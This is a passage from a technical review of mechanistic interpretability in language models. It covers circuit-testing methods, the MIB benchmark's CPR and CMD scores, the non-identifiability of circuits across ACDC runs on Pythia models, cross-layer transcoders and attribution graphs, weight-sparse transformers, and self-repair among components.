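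Wang and colleagues used the same logic to test their hypothesis that the duplicate-token and induction heads mainly report where the repeated name first appeared, rather than which name it is. Patching these heads with outputs from prompts where the position signal was altered reduced the logit difference by at least 88 percent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. When the prompts instead had a different repeated name in the same position, the reduction was less than 8 percent as large. If the heads passed on the name, we would expect the opposite result.

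Redwood Research applied the full method to induction in a small language model and to a model that checks whether brackets are balanced. Miller and colleagues point out that the method is often impractical for larger models, because it may need a separate prompt for each of the exponentially many paths from input to output.

Passing the test doesn't prove that a hypothesis is complete. The hypothesis that every activation matters permits no replacements, so it passes automatically. A hypothesis in which head A matters and head B is irrelevant would pass too, because A still supplies the answer when the experimenter scrambles B. Causal scrubbing can expose a false claim about what a component uses, but, like faithfulness, it can miss a silent backup such as B.

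Researchers can also use a circuit to predict how the model will behave on prompts they didn't use to find it. If GPT-2 small picks the right name by detecting which one is repeated, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the sentence in which John gives the gift, and the model rated "John" as more likely than "Mary" 23 percent of the time. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was only 0.4 percent. This supports the general account of how the circuit works, although Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit.

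### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

If every research group chooses its own test, nobody can tell which search method finds better circuits, so *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, sets a standard procedure. Its circuit track uses IOI, addition, subtraction, simple multiple-choice questions, and easy and hard sets of school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, and not every model is tested on every task.

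The benchmark scores methods instead of individual circuits. A method supplies circuits of many sizes, and f(k) is the faithfulness of the one that contains a proportion k of the model's connections. As in the formula above, 0 corresponds to ablating everything and 1 to the intact model. Two scores summarise the resulting curve:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. The benchmark approximates both areas from measurements at a few circuit sizes.

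The scores treat overshooting in opposite ways. Here are four invented curves.

| Faithfulness | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at every size | 1 | 0 |
| 2 at every size | 2 | 1 |
| 0 at every size | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 for the smaller half of sizes, 1.5 for the larger half | 1 | 0.5 |

Of the two metrics, only CMD is suited to testing whether a circuit explains the behaviour. CPR ranks a circuit with twice the model's preference for the right answer above one that matches the model exactly, while CMD ranks that stronger circuit level with one that can't do the task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report on a competition that used the benchmark, recommends CPR for finding components that help performance and CMD for explaining the whole algorithm, including its unhelpful parts.

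*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD penalises methods for correctly finding components that oppose the answer. Such a method gives these components high absolute scores and includes them early, which lowers faithfulness and raises the distance. The objection is fair for small circuits, where a few strong opposing heads may outweigh the supporting heads found so far. But the intact model contains both kinds of head, so a circuit that includes them in the right balance would still score close to 0.

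CPR and CMD also give little weight to small circuits, which are the ones people can hope to understand, because the range from 1 to 2 percent of the model counts as much as the range from 50 to 51 percent. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead average over sizes on a logarithmic scale and cap faithfulness at 1. In one of their examples, a curve that stayed at zero until the circuit held about 1 percent of the components, then rose above 1, scored better on both CPR and CMD than a curve that rose from the start. Its logarithmic average was lower, at 0.59 compared with 0.76.

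No method currently leads on every measure. A version of EAP-IG had the best average performance in the original 2025 results. In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* compared RelP, which changes how gradients pass through parts of the model, with the methods in the original paper. RelP had the best CMD on three of the five Llama-3.1 tasks and the second best on the other two.

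Matryoshka Attribution, which leads on CPR mostly by overshooting, does badly on CMD. Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who developed JuntaLearner, compared the two methods on twelve combinations of model and task, using Matryoshka Attribution's published circuits and a single JuntaLearner run that they had not tuned for the benchmark. The average CMD was about 0.92 for Matryoshka Attribution and 0.24 for JuntaLearner. Matryoshka Attribution still did better on the logarithmic average of faithfulness, which gives no credit for overshooting, so its small circuits recover the behaviour well.

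### When several circuits pass

Even a perfect score leaves open whether a different circuit would score just as well, as {A} and {B} do on faithfulness.

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied how common this is in networks small enough to check exhaustively. They borrowed the idea of identifiability from statistics: an explanation is identifiable if only one satisfies the chosen criteria. They trained small networks of MLP layers on logical functions and listed every candidate explanation. None of the standard criteria picked out a single one:

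- Several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error.
- A single circuit had several valid interpretations.
- Several algorithms aligned perfectly with the network, meaning that swapping internal states between inputs always changed the output as the algorithm predicted.
- A single algorithm aligned perfectly with several different subspaces of the network's activations.

According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, the number of valid explanations in these experiments grew dramatically with network size. Their own study looked for the same problem in language models, using a task in which the model had to continue a repeated sequence of unrelated words. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, and added a control condition that mixed all four. They ran ACDC three times for each condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave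 75 circuits.

To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections found in both by the number found in either. They also added the connections that appeared in only one condition to the core that all five conditions shared, and measured how much accuracy improved. If these connections did something special for rare words, they should have helped much less with common ones.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on other conditions as a share of gain on own |
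|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% |

In the largest model, two runs on the same band shared well under half of their connections, yet the circuits did equally well on each other's test prompts. The connections that seemed specific to one band helped almost as much on the others. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialisation. They conclude that ACDC samples from a family of interchangeable circuits, and that small differences in the prompts determine which one it returns.

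The test could have failed to detect real differences, so a further experiment used small transformers trained to answer by two rules, either copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised table. In six of these models, direct ablation confirmed that the two rules used different components. In these six, circuits for different rules had an overlap of only 0.21, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement in the Pythia models again found circuits that differed in structure but transferred well.

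Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that the circuits are different samples of one mechanism, against the pessimistic view that each is an arbitrary choice among many and that passing a test is therefore weak evidence of how the model works. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. The core shared by all five contained a high proportion of previous-token and induction heads, which were already known to perform this kind of copying.

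Their removal experiments also count against the pessimistic view. Removing any one of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to zero or, in six cases, to less than half a percent. If the model contained several independent circuits for the task, the others would have kept working.

The evidence for a shared mechanism has limits. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose a task that needs only one kind of computation, so the result doesn't show how often a model uses several mechanisms for a more varied task. They cite a 2026 study in which Franco and colleagues found systematically different circuits for different IOI sentence patterns but did not test whether the circuits were interchangeable. Transfer was also uneven. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words scored 92 percent on more common ones, but circuits found on more common words scored only 72 percent on rarer ones. The researchers attribute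 this to the rare-word circuits being larger.

The Pythia results also address only part of the challenge from Méloux and colleagues. Showing that many circuits do the same thing leaves open several incompatible interpretations of what they do. Causal scrubbing and testing predictions on new prompts can eliminate some of these interpretations, but finding more faithful circuits cannot.

Claims about individual connections have the weakest support. In the four larger models, 52 to 79 percent of a circuit's connections were missing from at least one other run on the same band. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs, which raised accuracy by about five percentage points in their experiments.

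## Changing the unit of analysis

Searches may disagree about a circuit's connections partly because heads and layers are the wrong units. A transformer's designers choose how many heads each layer has, but nothing in training forces a head to do only one job, or a job to stay within one head. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) point out that heads and whole MLP layers play many unrelated roles across different texts. Single neurons are smaller, but they often respond to unrelated concepts too, perhaps partly because of superposition.

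If a model splits one function across several components, testing them one at a time can make the function look redundant. Suppose three heads each send 1.0 to a neuron that gives its full output whenever it receives at least 2.0. Removing any one head changes nothing, so each looks dispensable. Removing all three stops the neuron's output.

Ahmad and colleagues found a related effect between neurons. In three of their four models, two neurons share much of the signal for the right answer. Over part of the range, disturbing both neurons changed the later units' contributions by more than the sum of the changes from disturbing each alone. They attribute the excess to the signal that the second neuron still carries when they disturb only the first.

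Treating the three heads as one unit would simplify the account of what the model computes, but any one of them could still be removed without hurting the model's performance. Splitting components into smaller units also can't explain a backup that stays inactive until another component is removed.

### Features and transcoders

One proposal is to analyze learned features instead of heads and neurons. A feature is a direction in the model's activations, with a strength that is zero on most tokens. A sparse autoencoder learns features by reconstructing a layer's activations from a few features at a time. A transcoder, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, instead learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Transcoders suit circuit analysis better because they approximate the layer's computation, whereas sparse autoencoders describe only its result. Mueller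 argues that zero ablation is easier to justify for sparse autoencoder features than for heads, because a feature's default value is zero.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read the residual stream at one layer and write to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

a(k) = JumpReLU(E(k) r(k))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ D(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over all layers k up to ℓ

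Here r(k) is the residual stream at layer k, a(k) holds the strengths of that layer's features, and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted output of MLP layer ℓ. E and D are learned matrices, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on active features. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised error of about 11.5 percent. A transcoder with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, had an error of 21.7 percent.

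A feature in a cross-layer transcoder can write to many layers, so it can replace a series of similar features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this path to features in layer 1. On one prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

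Repeated features may exist because the norm of the residual stream often grows exponentially across layers. Each normalisation divides by that norm, so a signal shrinks relative to the rest unless later layers amplify it. If several layers amplify the same signal, ablating one of them could do little damage, even though they all serve that function.

Merging these features also loses information. In the layer-by-layer version, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforce each other. The merged graph omits this exchange. Ameisen and colleagues accept that the graph is unfaithful if the original model works this way. A merged feature also can't show whether one amplifying layer could make up for another.

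A function can also be split across several features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specialised as the transcoder grew, so the researchers group related ones by hand into "supernodes". *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which works with images, compares each feature in one autoencoder with combinations of features in another trained from a different random start, because a one-to-one match would miss a feature that has split. Ablating a single feature can therefore understate a function's importance, just as ablating a single head can.

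### Attribution graphs

When Ameisen and colleagues ran the research model with the transcoder in place of its MLP layers, the most likely next token matched the original's on about 50 percent of test prompts. They had excluded tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with at least 80 percent confidence. To study a single prompt, they build a closer copy, the local replacement model:

1. Replace the MLP layers with the transcoder's features.
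2. Fix all attention weights and normalisation scaling factors at their values from the original run.
3. At each position and layer, add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction.

The copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, because the error terms supply whatever the transcoder fails to capture, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains. The matching output therefore isn't evidence that the two work in the same way.

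The second step makes the effects between features linear, because once the transcoder replaces the MLP layers, the attention weights and scaling factors are the only nonlinear parts left between one feature and the next. The input to a feature t, before its threshold, is therefore a sum over earlier sources s:

input(t) = Σ a(s) · w(s→t)

The weight w(s→t) sums over all routes from s to t along the residual stream and through attention heads. If one source has a strength of 2.0 and a weight of 0.4, a second contributes −0.3, and an error term contributes 0.2, the input to t is 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.7.

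These contributions are the edges of an attribution graph, whose nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the output logits. A full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. This typically removes about 90 percent of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20 percent.

### Checking the graph in the original model

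The graph describes the copy, so Ameisen and colleagues test its predictions by changing features in the original model. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph has one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When they set the features for numbers ending in 6 to the negative of their usual strength, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit changed to that of 9 + 9. Negating the features for numbers ending in 9 instead gave 91, although the same reasoning would predict 92, from 6 + 6.

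*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that such checks are partly independent of the transcoder. The transcoder supplies the features, but the original model produces the answer, so a misleading graph would tend to predict effects that don't appear.

A check on a single edge is much less independent. Ameisen and colleagues keep the attention weights fixed during these interventions and hold the MLP outputs in a chosen range of layers at precomputed values. They concede that the experiment is then "nearly forced" to confirm a direct edge. Testing whether a change in feature A affects feature C through feature B is more demanding.

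They also measured the agreement more broadly:

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Influence of one feature on another in the graph, and the effect of ablating the first in the original model | Rank correlation of 0.72 over 20 prompts |
| Direction of a disturbance's effects in the copy and the original, one layer later | Cosine similarity of about 0.8 |
| Full effects of the same disturbance, one layer later | Normalised squared error of about 0.4 |

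The graph is therefore a fairly good guide to which features affect which, but the discrepancies grow over later layers, especially in the size of the effects. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalisation causes this.

The correlation of 0.72 doesn't rule out self-repair either, because the ranking would stay the same if later components halved every effect. Ameisen and colleagues mention that inactive components might respond to an ablation and weaken its effect. To change the answer, they often have to push a feature to a negative multiple of its usual strength instead of to zero. They think this is because their interventions capture only part of each mechanism, but self-repair could produce the same result.

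These figures have had little independent testing on language models. *DifFRACT* (2026) built similar graphs for FLUX.1, an image-generation model, then ablated features in the unmodified model. It found agreement comparable to what Ameisen and colleagues reported, though its test was not identical and its 86 target features came from its own case studies.

### Where compensation can hide

Fixing every head's attention weights at their original values excludes the best-understood kind of self-repair, in which heads shift their attention when other heads are removed. In the IOI circuit, copy-suppression and backup heads respond this way to the loss of the name movers.

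An attribution graph would also merge these heads. The edge from "Mary" in the prompt to the "Mary" logit adds up the effects that pass through name movers, backup heads and copy-suppression heads, so the graph shows their net contribution but not which head could replace another.

Fixing attention can also leave the main step of a computation out of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The graph traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the induction step that matches the two occurrences of "Aunt".

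Fixing the scaling factors similarly prevents repair by normalisation in the copy. The original model can still rescale its activations during an intervention, which may partly explain why effect sizes differ between the two.

The graph also omits silent backups, because it includes only active features. Ameisen and colleagues describe how features for known people and things suppress "can't answer" features in Haiku. On a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive and don't appear in the graph, although their inactivity is part of why the model answers. The researchers found them by comparing this prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin". To find such features without a second prompt, they suggest looking for those that are "one ablation away" from being active. This closely resembles the search for backup heads by conditional co-ablation.

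The error terms can also contain compensation. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of the graph the error terms account for. The replacement score is the proportion of influence on the output that comes from the input tokens through complete paths rather than starting at an error term. The completeness score, which is unrelated to the completeness test for circuits, gives partial credit according to how much of each important node's input the features explain. In one example graph, the replacement score was 0.61 and the completeness score was 0.80.

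*Circuit-Diff* (2026) measured these scores after changing the model but not the transcoder. Over 20 trials, each editing one fact in the model, the median replacement score on prompts about that fact fell by about 0.3, while the completeness score fell by only about 0.06. *Circuit-Diff* concludes that the error terms absorbed what the transcoder could no longer represent. An ablation doesn't change the weights, but it too can produce activations unlike those in the transcoder's training data. If a backup is active only after an ablation, the transcoder has had little chance to learn a feature for it.

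### Models with mostly zero weights

Researchers use transcoders to look for simpler units in a finished model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead train models that have few connections to begin with. The models resemble GPT-2 and are trained on Python code. After each update, the training procedure sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. Training starts with all weights in use and usually reaches the target sparsity halfway through. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The researchers also keep only about one in four activations.

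They then find a circuit for each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The nodes are much smaller than heads and include single neurons, individual channels within a head, and single entries that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Every nonzero weight between two nodes is an edge. The researchers use mask learning, with mean ablation over the training data, to find the smallest circuit that reaches a target loss.

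At the same training loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

Gao and colleagues test whether each circuit is both sufficient and necessary. Each circuit still does the task on its own, although they also rescale and shift the final logits and are unsure whether this correction is valid. When they remove only the circuit, the model's performance collapses.

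As with the Pythia circuits, this collapse is evidence against a full backup outside the circuit, unless the backup depends on one of the removed nodes. But removing all the nodes together can't show whether some of them compensate for others.

Researchers used their understanding of one circuit to predict failures in the whole model. The circuit decides how many brackets to close by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. A very long list should dilute this average, and the model did make more mistakes on long nested lists.

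However, the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. At a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model larger improves the trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models easy to interpret beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

### From sparse models to ordinary ones

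Gao and colleagues report that the two kinds of model tend to predict the same tokens poorly, and that ordinary models of similar ability also make mistakes on long lists. But two models can make the same mistakes for different reasons.

A more direct experiment trains a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned maps called bridges that translate activations between them at every layer. The training also rewards runs that start in one model and finish in the other. The researchers changed the signal for the type of quotation mark in the sparse model, then used a bridge to apply the corresponding change to the ordinary model. The ordinary model's probability of closing the string with the other mark rose steeply. The effect was weaker on a second task, which tested whether a line of code should end in a colon.

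The experiment shows that the ordinary model contains a usable signal for the same distinction, but not that it relies on one small circuit to compute or use that signal. Sparse training discourages a model from using more neurons than it needs, so it may remove the backups that make ordinary models hard to test. A lack of redundancy in sparse models would therefore be weak evidence that ordinary models lack it too.

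Interpreting weights individually doesn't carry over well from sparse models to ordinary ones either. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models one at a time, but could not do the same for Pythia-70M, the ordinary model it used as a control.

### Self-repair among features and weights

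There is very little direct evidence on whether learned features repair one another. Feature studies usually measure the damage from an ablation, not the response of other features. For example, when *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) removed nine features together, accuracy on a task fell from 100 to 18.4 percent. Removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6 percent on average. The nine features matter as a group, but the experiment doesn't show whether any of them would compensate for the loss of another.

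Feature circuits also leave out much of the model. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the sparse feature circuits that researchers have interpreted have a faithfulness of only 0.21, so a compensating feature could easily lie outside them.

The closest evidence comes from the neurons and weight-based directions that Ahmad and colleagues identified as counterweights. These units are smaller than heads, so compensation doesn't disappear just because the analysis is finer. But they come from the model's weights, whereas a learned feature may combine several of them or only parts of them.

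Some redundancy also remains in weight-sparse models. In the bracket circuit, attention heads in layers 2 and 3 write closely matching signals to the same entry of the residual stream. Setting the layer 3 signal to zero raised the model's loss by 0.004 per token, while replacing it with a rescaled copy of the layer 2 signal raised the loss by only 0.0007. Gao and colleagues concluded that layer 3 mostly amplifies layer 2, so they removed layer 3 from the circuit and strengthened layer 2 by hand. These results show that the two layers duplicate a signal, but not that either layer changes its output when the other fails.

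Rushing and Nanda's measure of self-repair in attention heads would also work for features, as long as the experimenter let attention and normalisation recompute. Repeating the measurement for a whole supernode would help distinguish self-repair from cases where one function is split across several features.
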